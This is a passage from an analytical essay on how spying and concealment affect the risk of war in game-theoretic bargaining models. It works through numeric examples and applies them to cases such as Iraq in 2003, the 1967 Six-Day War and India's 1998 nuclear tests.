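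The two theories disagree about monitoring largely because they differ on what A responds to. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A attacks any programme it finds, so the risk of detection can deter B from starting one. In Bas and Coe's model, if the states have no agreement, A ignores B's investment and reacts only to its progress, so B has no reason to hold back. If they have an agreement, A can punish B for investing at all, and better monitoring helps keep the peace much as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model. Coe therefore finds that whether an agreement can work depends heavily on A's ability to catch cheating. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that states mostly reach such agreements when a programme is rudimentary or nearly complete, and that B may refuse an early one if it expects better terms later.

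Bas and Coe also test whether estimates of a programme's progress predict attacks. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, in peacetime, states attacked in about 6 percent of cases when the estimated time to a weapon was under four years, and in 1.9 percent when it was longer. They were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was under four years. This fits the model, but the estimates are nearly all American, even where another state was the likely attacker. Bas and Coe also note that the United States tends to watch friendly states less closely. Some of the pattern may therefore come from hostility, which makes a government more likely both to watch a programme closely and to attack it.

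### False alarms and misses

In Debs and Monteiro's model, spies can miss a real programme but never raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. Every mistaken war in the model therefore happens because A attacks an unarmed B, fearing that its spies might have missed a programme.

False alarms can also lead to war, even when spies detect most programmes. In the basic model with d = 0.3, k = 0.1 and C = 0.2, there is no war if A's spies detect a programme 80 percent of the time, because this is above the threshold of two thirds. But if they also report a programme one time in ten when B has none, the risk of war is 20 percent, and a third of the wars are against an unarmed B. If B never armed, every alarm would be false and A would have no reason to act on one, but if A ignored alarms, B would arm. In equilibrium, B arms one time in five, which makes an alarm correct two times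 in three, just often enough for A to be willing to attack.

Raising s to 0.9 would halve the misses but cut the risk of war only to 18 percent. Reducing false alarms from one in ten to one in a hundred would cut the risk to about 2 percent. An intelligence service that reports every suspicious sign will miss fewer programmes, but its warnings may deter less, because neither its own government nor the rival can be sure they mean anything.

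Coe considers both errors in the model of advancing programmes. If a report that B is still in the first stage may be wrong, a crisis dies down more slowly. If a report that B has reached the second stage may be wrong, A may wait for another report before attacking. Both errors make mistaken wars more likely and an agreement harder to enforce.

Real attacks are hard to classify as correct or mistaken. An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the programmes states have targeted were officially peaceful and under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. A safeguarded reactor may be peaceful, or it may be the first stage of a weapons programme that its owner has not yet decided to finish.

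### Iraq in 2003

Iraq is the best-known false alarm over a suspected weapons programme, but the United States had earlier missed a real one there. After the 1991 Gulf War, most observers were surprised at how close Iraq had come to a nuclear weapon, according to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Inspectors then spent years dismantling the programme. They had been absent for almost four years when Iraq agreed, in September 2002, to let them back in.

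Inspections resumed on 27 November. By the end of February, UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice and almost always with prompt access, according to the commission's report, published by the news site Scoop. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, which looked for nuclear weapons work, told the Security Council on 27 January that the agency should be able to give credible assurance within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, provided that Iraq cooperated, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). On 14 February he said that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a programme even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (2003).

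On 7 March ElBaradei reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, and no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the same meeting that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, according to the United Nations' published record. PBS (2003) reported that Blix also warned that inspectors could hardly guarantee that Iraqis spoke freely in interviews inside Iraq. The invasion began on 20 March. It later became clear that Iraq had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and no consistent programme to make them.

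Debs and Monteiro argue that a rational government could still have chosen this war. American leaders expected that deterring or overthrowing a nuclear-armed Iraq would be far worse for the United States than defeating an unarmed one. In the model's terms, d was very large compared with C. If the weapon would do a hundred times as much harm as the war, a suspicion of 1 percent is enough to justify attacking. Debs and Monteiro connect this to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat some unlikely but disastrous threats as certain.

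The attacks of 11 September 2001 help to explain the timing of the Iraq war, because they made American leaders more afraid that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists and less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time. North Korea had a real programme, but it could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war there would have been much more dangerous.

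This account fits the choice of target better than it fits what the inspectors were learning. Debs and Monteiro call the inspection results ambiguous, and quote the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that Western governments could not responsibly have judged that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. But those programmes included chemical and biological weapons. The large shift in power in Debs and Monteiro's argument comes from nuclear weapons, and the inspectors' findings on those were much clearer. The post on Duck of Minerva calls the administration's nuclear claims "simply outlandish" and accuses it of using the broad term "weapons of mass destruction" to blur the difference.

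The inspectors also expected to know more within months. In Debs and Monteiro's basic model, A must decide before it can learn more. In Bas and Coe's model, a crisis eases when a state learns that its rival's programme is still rudimentary, as happened in the 1990s. If intelligence had been decisive in 2003, the reports from January to March should have made waiting more attractive, unless American leaders thought that Iraq could finish a weapon within those few months or that inspectors would miss it however long they searched. Debs and Monteiro report that the United States demanded incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed. No search could fully meet that demand, and Iraq had its own reasons for leaving some doubt.

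The political scientist David Lake thinks bargaining theory captures much of the conflict but that misjudgement caused the Iraq War. In Lake's view, Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and did not get the best available information about what a war would cost, while Saddam Hussein misread American resolve. Replying to Debs and Monteiro on Duck of Minerva, Lake wrote that being able to build a rational model that predicts preventive war "does not make it the right model". His point about costs is a particular problem for the model. The suspicion needed to justify an attack is C/d, so a government that underestimates the cost of war by half will attack on half as much suspicion, however good its spies are.

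Debs and Monteiro concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought a nuclear Iraq would be so dangerous. The theory shows how a government with that fear might act, even if the fear was unreasonable. Coe's dissertation offers another rational explanation, in which the United States went to war because the costs of arming made peace with Iraq more expensive than fighting. On that view, even proof that Iraq had no nuclear programme in March 2003 might not have prevented the war, since the United States would still have had to pay to keep Iraq from starting one later.

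## How do states respond when they expect to be watched?

In the models so far, A's ability to spy is fixed. In practice B can reduce it by refusing inspections, working at night or planting false reports. What B wants to hide depends on how A uses the information. If A makes better offers to armed rivals, as in the model of finished weapons, an unarmed B gains by hiding its weakness. If A attacks rivals that are arming, an arming B gains by hiding its programme, and an unarmed B wants to prove that it has none.

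If armed states can prove their strength, an unarmed state should find it hard to hide its weakness, because armed states would offer proof and a rival would take silence as a sign of weakness. Lindsey gives an example from the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Union officer at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused several demands to surrender because the Confederates might have been exaggerating their numbers. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and the garrison surrendered. If states still often remain unsure of each other's strength, armed states must also have reasons to keep quiet.

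### Deterrence by doubt

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, suggest one such reason. In their model, a small power, B, can try to acquire advanced weapons in secret, and a big power, A, then decides whether to attack. B can allow inspections, which are always accurate. A may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which attacks whether or not B is armed, or an opportunist, which attacks only if B seems likely enough to be unarmed. B also has a small chance of being "crazy" and might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. If B revealed its weapons when other armed states stay silent, A might conclude that B is crazy and attack, so even an armed B may refuse inspections.

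If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed B expects opportunists to attack, so it tries to arm. If B never lets inspectors in, opportunists have to consider that B may be armed. This "deterrence by doubt" protects an unarmed B and gives it less reason to buy weapons.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, show the size of the effect. If A attacks, B loses 1 if it is unarmed and 0.2 if it is armed. B gives up 0.2 to try to arm, and the attempt works half the time. A's gain from attacking an unarmed B is equally likely to be anything from −0.4 to 0.6, and its gain is 0.8 lower if B is armed. If A leaves B armed, A loses 0.2, or 1 if B is crazy, which has a probability of one in ten. Trying to arm reduces B's loss by an average of 0.4 if A attacks and by nothing otherwise, so a normal B is indifferent about trying when the chance of an attack is 0.2/0.4, or 50 percent.

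| | B always discloses | B never discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A normal B tries to arm | 100% | 41% |
| B ends up armed | 50% | 23% |
| A attacks | 34% | 50% |

A prefers secrecy here whether it is a dove, an opportunist or a hawk, because B is much less likely to be armed. But A is also more likely to attack, since fewer weapons deter it. When A's possible gains are spread evenly, as in this example, secrecy makes war more likely whenever it makes B arm less. Baliga and Sjöström judge ambiguity by how well off it leaves the two countries, but someone who cared only about avoiding war would choose the inspections.

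The case for ambiguity also depends on the price of weapons. If they are so expensive that B would not arm even when A can see everything, A loses nothing by removing all doubt about whether B has armed. When A can choose whether to demand inspections, some opportunists may do so, but hawks and doves do not, because they would act the same way whatever the inspectors found. B learns from the demand that A will discover any weakness, so it arms.

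Spies, unlike inspectors, do not need state B's permission. By not inspecting, state A in effect promises not to exploit B's weakness, but a government with excellent spies cannot make that promise.

### Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons

Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq as an example of deterrence by doubt. According to a 2006 study they cite by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

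Later research has weakened the example. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. He adds that the Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later backed away from it. Iraq had publicly denied having the weapons for a decade, and Saddam told his own officials the same in the late 1990s: "We have nothing; not even one screw."

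The denials do not show whether Iraq wanted to create doubt, because armed and unarmed states can both issue them, and in the model B creates doubt by refusing inspections. But there is better evidence that Iraq refused for other reasons. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam had put the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups, in charge of hiding weapons from inspectors. According to Helfont, inspectors later demanded access to the agency to make sure that the deception had ended, after the United States had attempted a coup and its intelligence agencies had penetrated the inspection programme.

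Iraq's earlier lies also meant it had less to gain from honesty. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraq's leaders could not expect the sanctions to end whether they revealed more or kept denying. Iraq had destroyed its remaining illicit weapons in secret and without records, so it had little proof that they were gone. Even its attempts to avoid suspicion could look like guilt. American intelligence intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived, and the United States presented them as evidence of a cover-up. Iraqi records later showed that officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

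Whatever its cause, the doubt about Iraq's weapons was dangerous for Iraq. Baliga and Sjöström briefly mention a "tough dove", a type of state A that would leave an unarmed state B in peace but attack an armed one. Doubt protects a weak state from an opportunist, but it can give a tough dove a reason to attack. The American leaders who invaded Iraq over weapons it did not have look more like tough doves than opportunists.

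### Monitoring that reveals too much

Iraq could not prove its innocence without giving its enemies access that they might use against it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory on this problem. In its model, state A offers state B better terms as long as B does not arm, and B can allow monitoring so that A can check.

Let s be the probability that A detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, k its cost, and δ the weight on the next period. W is what B can obtain once it is armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and S is the total that the deal saves the two states. A can offer B enough to stop it from cheating if

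δ[λ + s(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either through monitoring or because the weapon appears. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The condition sets a minimum for s, which is higher if the weapon is quick to build or would greatly increase B's power.

The deal must also be safe for B. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it, so A's prospects in a conflict can improve as s rises. A could attack B while B is open to monitoring, and B could shut the monitors out and arm. If these two options are together worth more than the states have to share, no deal can satisfy both. The danger to B therefore sets a maximum for s. If A needs to detect 60 percent of violations, but anything above 40 percent leaves B too exposed, no level of monitoring will work. Coe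 and Vaynman find that without this danger, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Spying can help because it does not need B's cooperation. If A's spies can detect enough cheating by themselves, the states can agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted large warships without inspections. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one.

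The powers reached no agreement on air or land forces, however, partly because Britain wanted to hide a shortage of arms. France insisted on inspections because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only if other countries did not know. British leaders feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortage.

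Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed his personal security arrangements, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these. They argue that without this problem Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. That seems too confident, since Iraq gave inspectors prompt access to almost every site in early 2003 and the United States invaded anyway.

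Careful design can limit what inspections expose. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that the United States could not accept them itself. They later devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

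### Why strong states also hide

Lindsey argues that states hide the truth so that an enemy fights badly. This argument applies even to strong states that could prove their strength without giving anything up. In the model, state B has one well-known way to attack and another whose quality only B knows. Its enemy must decide which to prepare for.

Suppose B's known attack wins 40 percent of the time against an enemy prepared for it and 50 percent against an enemy prepared for an alternative attack. A strong B has an alternative that wins 62.5 percent of the time with surprise and 50 percent without it. A weak B has no alternative worth using. If B reveals whether it is strong or weak, the two sides settle according to the odds against a prepared enemy, so a strong B gets 0.50 and a weak B gets 0.40.

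Now suppose that B keeps quiet and fights, at a cost of 0.03, and that the enemy prepares for the known attack 70 percent of the time. A strong B then expects about 0.56, so it prefers war to disclosure. A weak B expects 0.40, the same as from a settlement, so it is willing to fight some of the time. It has to do so for the secret to survive, because if only strong states fought, the enemy would always prepare for the alternative attack. In equilibrium, five out of nine states that fight are weak. (A state whose two attacks are equally good would rather settle.)

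This requires strong states to be fairly rare, since otherwise the enemy would make an offer generous enough to avoid war. It also requires surprise to be moderately valuable. If surprise matters very little, B might as well disclose the truth, and if it matters a lot, the enemy would rather make concessions than take the risk.

Lindsey's example of a strong state is the United States in 1991. Iraq expected a direct assault on Kuwait, which American planners thought would cause about 10,000 American casualties. They expected only 3,000 to 5,000 from the "left hook", an attack through the desert to the west. The United States could have used receivers on sale to the public to show Iraq that satellite navigation made this attack possible, but the plan depended on surprise.

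A spy who learned the American plan might have prevented the war, because in the model B always prefers a settlement to fighting an informed enemy. Counting troops would not have been enough, since newspapers had already published the general numbers and Iraq still did not know how the United States would use its troops.

Inaccurate intelligence can leave a state worse prepared than if it had none. In early 1756 British sources reported a large fleet of French flat-bottomed boats ready to invade England, although France had no troop transports in its Channel ports. France had decided to attack the British-held island of Minorca instead, but kept up a show of preparations on the Channel. Britain kept too many ships at home, and France took the island. Lindsey concludes that Britain's overestimate of French strength contributed to the war, whereas under most bargaining models it would have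 made Britain more willing to compromise.

### Using a secret can give it away

Even when spying succeeds, a government may have to leave much of what it learns unused. If British ships had avoided every German submarine whose orders the codebreakers had read, Germany would have realized that its codes were no longer safe.

Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, calculates how often a player should act on secret information. In each round, a player who knows what its rival will do can either use this knowledge, for a gain of 1, or deliberately guess wrong. The rival thinks the player may just be good at guessing, and updates its estimate of the player's success rate after each round. Once the estimate passes a limit, the rival ends the game, much as a government would change its codes.

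Suppose the rival's estimate starts at one in six, with the weight of six earlier rounds, and the limit is one in four. A single success would raise the estimate to two in seven and end the game. If the spy values the next round less than 0.62 times as much as this one, it should use the secret at once and lose it. Between 0.62 and 0.82, it should fail once on purpose and then succeed twice before the game ends. Above 0.82, it should keep the game going forever, so in the long run it can use what it knows only one time in four, or one time in ten if the limit is one in ten. Once a patient spy knows everything, its gains depend on how suspicious its rival is.

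Wang points out that the rival in the model is unrealistically mechanical, since a real rival would probably notice a regular pattern of failures followed by a success. Every opportunity in the model is also equally valuable. If some were worth more, the spy would do better to save its secret for those. A government that did this might let a small crisis get worse to protect a source it would need in a large war.

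India's nuclear tests show what a government can gain and lose by revealing an intelligence source. In 1995 American satellites photographed India preparing for a nuclear test at Pokhran. When Indian officials asked why the United States expected a test, the American ambassador showed them the pictures, according to Clark (2021). India suspended the preparations, but it had learned what the satellites could see. It held its tests in May 1998, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* reports that American intelligence had no advance knowledge of them.

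Showing the pictures may have delayed the test by up to three years. Better concealment only partly explains why the test came as a surprise. The National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington that publishes declassified documents, says that satellite images could have given early warning in 1998 but that nobody analysed them in time. India had also just elected a government committed to nuclear weapons.

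Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal that another state is breaking international rules, but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. An international organization that can keep secrets may help, because it can study the evidence and act on it without publishing it. This could make spying more useful for enforcing an arms agreement, if the other members trust conclusions they cannot check.

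### The cost of spying and hiding

Pecht and Tishler (2012), in *The Value of Military Intelligence*, model two countries that divide their budgets between civilian spending, weapons and intelligence. When a country knows little about its rival, it plans against a larger force than the rival has. It overestimates the force by a fraction g/(1 + m/h), where m is its spending on intelligence, g measures its caution, and h is the spending that halves the error. If g is 0.5, a country that spends nothing on intelligence plans against a force 50 percent too large, and one that spends h plans against a force 25 percent too large.

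Pecht and Tishler assume that intelligence improves a country's estimates and also makes its weapons more effective, by an amount that depends on how much the country spends relative to its rival. The second benefit creates a "knowledge race" alongside the arms race; without it, neither country's spending would affect the other's. When one country's intelligence becomes more effective, it buys fewer weapons and spends more on intelligence. Its rival responds by spending more on intelligence too, and ends up worse off.

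Pecht and Tishler fit the model to Israel and Syria from 1996 to 2009 and estimate that intelligence spending was more than twice as effective in Israel as in Syria. Syria published no figures for this spending, so they had to assume how much it spent. The model also leaves out war, so it shows how spying can shift spending from weapons to intelligence, but not whether the two countries become less likely to fight.

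Concealment also has drawbacks, which is a good reason to doubt that it cancels the effects of spying. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a government with secret hostile plans has to monitor its own officials and restrict what they tell each other, which can make the plans much less effective. If secrecy is difficult, a lack of hostile signs is evidence of peaceful intentions.

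According to the Indian website DailyO, army engineers rehearsed for a year and a half before the 1998 tests. Teams worked at the site only at night, and before dawn they put everything back where it had been the day before.

Debs and Monteiro's basic model suggests that such costs can prevent war. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that A would detect an open programme 80 percent of the time but a hidden one only 50 percent. If hiding adds nothing to the weapon's cost of 0.1, the risk of war is 60 percent. If hiding adds at least 0.05, B does not arm and there is no war. Spying can therefore prevent arming even if it would miss half of all hidden programmes, as long as it forces B to hide and hiding adds enough to the cost.

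Concealment that slows a programme down also gives spies more time to find it. If they have a 5 percent chance of discovering a hidden programme each year, they will find 19 percent of programmes that take four years and 34 percent of those that take eight.

However, secrecy could protect some weapons research that would not survive in the open. *Secret Innovation* (2024), an article in the journal *International Organization*, finds that secretive national security institutions should on average produce different innovations from open ones. A manager who chooses not to look closely at a controversial project can let it continue and still benefit if it shows promise.

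Concealment mainly burdens states that are building weapons. An unarmed state that wants to keep its rivals unsure whether it is armed may only have to turn inspectors away. If spies then discover that it is unarmed, its rivals' doubt no longer protects it, and it has more reason to build the weapons.

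## Can good intelligence make attacking more attractive?

Spies can discover that a rival is unarmed and therefore easier to attack. They can also find a specific weakness, such as a gap in a radar network or the hour when pilots leave their cockpits for breakfast. Knowing about such a weakness corrects the spying state's estimate of its odds, and it also improves those odds if the state attacks before the rival fixes the weakness.

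### A secret that loses value

In the earlier dispute, A wins a war with probability 0.6, fighting costs each side 0.1, and B will concede at most 0.7 of the territory. Suppose A's spies find a gap in B's air defences, and attacking while it is open would raise A's chance of winning to 0.85. War is now worth 0.75 to A, more than B will concede, so A attacks. A will attack whenever using the secret raises its chance of winning by more than the two sides' total cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

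If B knew about the gap in its radar and could not close it, B would concede up to 0.95 to avoid a war. But B can close the gap, so A would lose its advantage by revealing it to justify a larger share. B would repair its radar and go back to offering 0.7.

A smaller secret can also lead to war if it will not last. Suppose the gap raises A's chance of winning only to 0.75, so that attacking is worth 0.65. A would rather have a settlement at 0.7, and could negotiate for a month to get one. If the talks fail, A can still attack, but by then B may have closed the gap, and war would be worth only 0.5 again. If the gap is certain to stay open, A loses nothing by talking first. If there is a one in three chance that B will close it within the month, A should talk only if the talks are more likely than not to succeed. If B is certain to close it, A should talk only if the chance of success is above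 75 percent.

Engelsberg Ideas calls this kind of information advantage a "wasting asset". A state has little reason to save such a secret, as it might save a broken code, because the secret may be worthless next month. The danger is greatest when the target doesn't know what the spy has seen. A state that knows satellites are passing overhead can at least move or cover its aircraft.

### What Israel knew in 1967

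The Six-Day War is the standard example. In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely warned Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai peninsula, on Israel's border, and had the United Nations peacekeepers there removed. On 22 May he closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to Asia. Israel attacked on 5 June and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours.

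Israeli intelligence had followed the Egyptian build-up almost unit by unit. On 26 May 1967, Israel's military intelligence chief, Aharon Yariv, briefed a parliamentary committee (Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, 1967). He listed five Egyptian squadrons in Sinai by aircraft type, about 70 planes in all, and mentioned a tank unit that had taken a week to arrive. He also considered an Egyptian attack the least likely of Nasser's options.

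The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* (1967) describes how Israel used its intelligence. Israeli jets set out four to five hours after dawn. According to the military historian Hammel, Egyptian bases went on alert every dawn, and the crews were having breakfast by the time the jets arrived. The pilots flew very low through gaps in radar coverage, and some approached over the Mediterranean. They found aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip in the open. Israel also counted on poor communications between the Arab states to give it time to finish with Egypt before turning to Syria and Jordan. It attacked 25 airfields on the first day.

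The CIA attributed Israel's success largely to standard weapons, skilful flying and "excellent intelligence". It also cited Israel's training and maintenance, and Arab forces' failure to disperse or shelter their aircraft during a crisis that many expected to end in war. Israel's knowledge of the airfields was valuable because its air force could use it.

### Did the intelligence cause the war?

Some statements by Israeli leaders fit the idea of a wasting asset. The cabinet's security transcripts, described in *Tablet* magazine, show a minister asking on 21 May how Israel's air force could destroy Egypt's before Egypt attacked. Two days later the army's head of operations, Ezer Weizman, said Israel had lost the chance of strategic surprise but could still achieve tactical surprise. On 2 June the air force commander told ministers that every 24 hours of delay increased the losses Israel might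 suffer. Ginsburg reports in *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War* that another general at that meeting said Nasser had sent his army to the border before it was ready.

But Israel had known how to carry out the strike long before the war. According to Oren's *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, its air force had rehearsed the plan for several years. Even during the crisis, the cabinet waited two weeks. The interior minister said he trusted American promises more than the army's ability to break the Egyptians, and ministers expected thousands of Israeli deaths when they voted to fight. A government tempted by an easy victory would probably have moved faster and worried less.

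Besides losing surprise, the generals feared Egyptian troops digging in, Arab armies joining forces and the cost of keeping Israel's reserves mobilized. The chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, warned that attacking a fully prepared Egyptian army might cause as many as 50,000 casualties. A state with no spies would have had most of these reasons to strike early.

Historians have offered many other explanations. Karsh (2017), in *The Six Day War: An Inevitable Conflict*, argues that Arab rejection of a Jewish state made another war certain, and that the events of May affected only its timing. Bar-Zohar (2017), in *The War Nobody Wanted*, blames mistakes by almost everyone involved, starting with the false Soviet warning. Others have suggested that Israel's leaders wanted to distract the public from a recession, gain territory or bring Nasser down. Oren rejects these theories because Israeli documents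 show that the government tried hard to find a diplomatic solution.

*Too Little, Too Late* (Ginor and Remez, 2011) claims that the Soviet Union provoked Israel into attacking so that the Soviets could intervene. *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* (Elbahtimy) finds little sign of this in Egyptian records. When Egypt's defence minister visited Moscow in late May 1967, the Soviet premier told him that Egypt had already achieved enough.

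Fear of an Egyptian first strike was another motive. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Ministerial Committee on Security Issues* (1967) record Egyptian jets crossing into Israel on 26 May near its nuclear reactor at Dimona. According to the editor's notes, Weizman feared that about 40 bombers might attack the reactor that night.

Intelligence explains how Israel attacked, and why its generals were confident, better than it explains why there was a crisis. Bad intelligence may have done more to cause the crisis. The CIA counted Arab misjudgement of the two sides' relative strength among the major reasons for Israel's success. Outsiders could judge that strength correctly. According to Brookings' *The CIA's overlooked intelligence victory in the 1967 war*, American agencies concluded in late May that Israel would win any war and take Sinai within days. If Nasser had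 believed the same, he would have had good reason to leave the straits open.

Israeli intelligence may have prevented an attack during the crisis. In Oren's account, Egypt planned to strike on 27 May. Israel warned the United States, which passed the warning to Moscow, and the Soviet ambassador went to see Nasser at three in the morning. Nasser then called off the attack. In other accounts, he rejected the plan himself. If Oren is right, Israel gained from letting Egypt find out that it knew about the plan. Its knowledge of the airfields, by contrast, was useful only while Egypt was unaware of it.

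### When one side can force a battle

Egypt expected an Israeli attack but had no way to decline it. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2024) shows how much the option to decline a battle matters. Two commanders, A and B, each prepare one of two actions. For example, A prepares to attack in the north or the south, and B prepares to defend one of them. B wins if the two choices match, and A wins if they differ. Each commander picks either action with equal probability. Scouts then report what the other side has prepared. A's scouts are right with probability p and B's with probability q. Each commander can then fight or make a new plan, and if either makes a new plan, another round begins.

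Suppose first that a battle takes place only if both accept it. In any round, one side is in the winning position. If it is A, then A accepts when its scouts are right, with probability p, and B accepts only when its scouts are wrong, with probability 1 − q. If B is in the winning position, the chance that both accept is (1 − p)q. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance of a battle in each round is

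½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

With p = q = 2/3, this is 2/9. If both sides have perfect information, it is zero, because the side that would lose always backs out.

Now suppose that A has the initiative, meaning it can force a battle whenever its own scouts report a winning position. The scouts give that report half the time, however accurate they are. Better scouting therefore makes A more likely to win but does not change how often it attacks.

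| A's scouts are right | B's scouts are right | Battle per round if both must accept | Battle per round if A can force it | A's chance of winning a forced battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 22% | 50% | 67% |
| 9/10 | 9/10 | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| Always | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Always | Always | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The difference grows over time. With p = q = 2/3, the chance of a battle within three rounds is 53 percent if both sides must accept and 88 percent if A can force one.

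Kuhle concludes that good intelligence makes conflict less likely when both sides must accept battle. The fourth row of the table shows a limit to this. If B's scouts are no better than a coin toss, the chance of a battle stays at 25 percent even if A's scouts are perfect, because B can't tell when it is about to lose.

Kuhle also considers commanders who forget that the other side has scouts. With p = q = 2/3, each expects to win two thirds of the battles it accepts but wins only half. They overlook that an enemy's willingness to fight is a sign that its scouts have seen something encouraging. Fearon doubts that leaders make this inference, so overconfidence may be the more realistic assumption.

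Decoys help most against an opponent with the initiative. If A's scouts are right two times in three, a decoy that fools them one time in four makes their reports worthless, and an attacker who does not suspect decoys can do even worse than a coin toss. (In 1967 Israel appeared to have left Arab dummy aircraft undamaged, but the CIA cautioned that cannon fire would have had little visible effect on them.)

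The players in Kuhle's game cannot settle, and they lose nothing by fighting, so the game describes the search for a battle better than the decision to start a war. Including a loss from fighting makes good intelligence look more dangerous. Suppose A could keep a peaceful share worth 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1. A would then force a battle only if its scouts were right more than 70 percent of the time. At 67 percent it would stay at peace, and at 90 percent it would attack in half of all rounds.

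### Learning one's own strength

Governments also pay to find out how strong they are. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, according to a report that Gibilisco and colleagues cite. In their model, B can secretly assess its own strength before A makes an offer, but neither side spies on the other.

If learning its own strength is very expensive, B never does so, A offers exactly what B expects to get from fighting, and B accepts. If learning is cheap, B always learns, and it fights if it finds that it is stronger than A's offer reflects. The risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is intermediate, for one of two reasons, depending on how large the uncertainty about B's strength is relative to the cost of war.

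The numbers below come from applying their formulas to two examples. In both, B is unsure only about its chance of winning, and every value in the stated range is equally likely.

| | Smaller uncertainty | Larger uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| B's payoff from war | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Total cost of war | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A's best offer if B has not learned | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| A's best offer if B has learned | 0.35 | 0.20 |
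| Risk of war when learning is cheap | 33% | 80% |
| Highest risk, when learning costs a moderate amount | 43% | 84% |
| Risk when learning is too expensive | 0% | 0% |

When uncertainty is smaller, a slightly better offer makes an informed B much less likely to fight, so A offers 0.35 if it is sure that B has learned. When learning takes more resources, B learns only if the offer is close to what it expects from war, because that is when what it learns is most likely to change its decision. A's offer therefore falls towards 0.30. B learns less often, which reduces the risk of war, but it is more likely to reject the offer when it does learn. The second effect is larger, so the risk of war rises from 33 to 43 percent.

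When uncertainty is larger, A would have to give up too much to satisfy every possible B, so it makes a low offer of 0.20 to an informed B and accepts a high risk of war. A weak B that has learned its strength takes the offer, but a B that has not learned its strength expects 0.35 from war and refuses. When learning takes just enough resources that B sometimes skips it, A still makes the low offer most of the time, and some wars start only because B did not know it was weak. If learning takes even more resources, A makes the generous offer more often and the risk of war falls.

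Gibilisco and colleagues leave for later work both leaks to rivals and learning by the side that makes the offer, so we can only infer what would happen if A learned B's strength by spying. If B already knew its own strength, A could offer it exactly what it would get from war, and B would accept. The risk of war would fall to zero in both examples. The result is similar in the earlier model of a secret weapon, where B always knows whether it is armed and better spying never makes war more likely.

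The outcome could be different if A knew B's strength and B did not. In the second example, suppose A learns that B is as weak as it could be. Fighting would be worth 0.8 to A, while offering the 0.35 that B expects would leave A with 0.65. A would therefore offer less, and if B took the smaller offer for a bluff, the two would fight. With smaller uncertainty this problem need not arise, because A would do better to offer 0.30 than to fight even the weakest possible B.

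As with the gap in B's air defences, the danger appears when A knows of a weakness worth more than the total cost of war. If B's army is badly trained, A can show B the evidence and still have the advantage the next day, so the two may be able to settle. But A has to keep quiet about a hole in B's radar coverage, because B could then fix it.

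## Can the act of spying cause a crisis?

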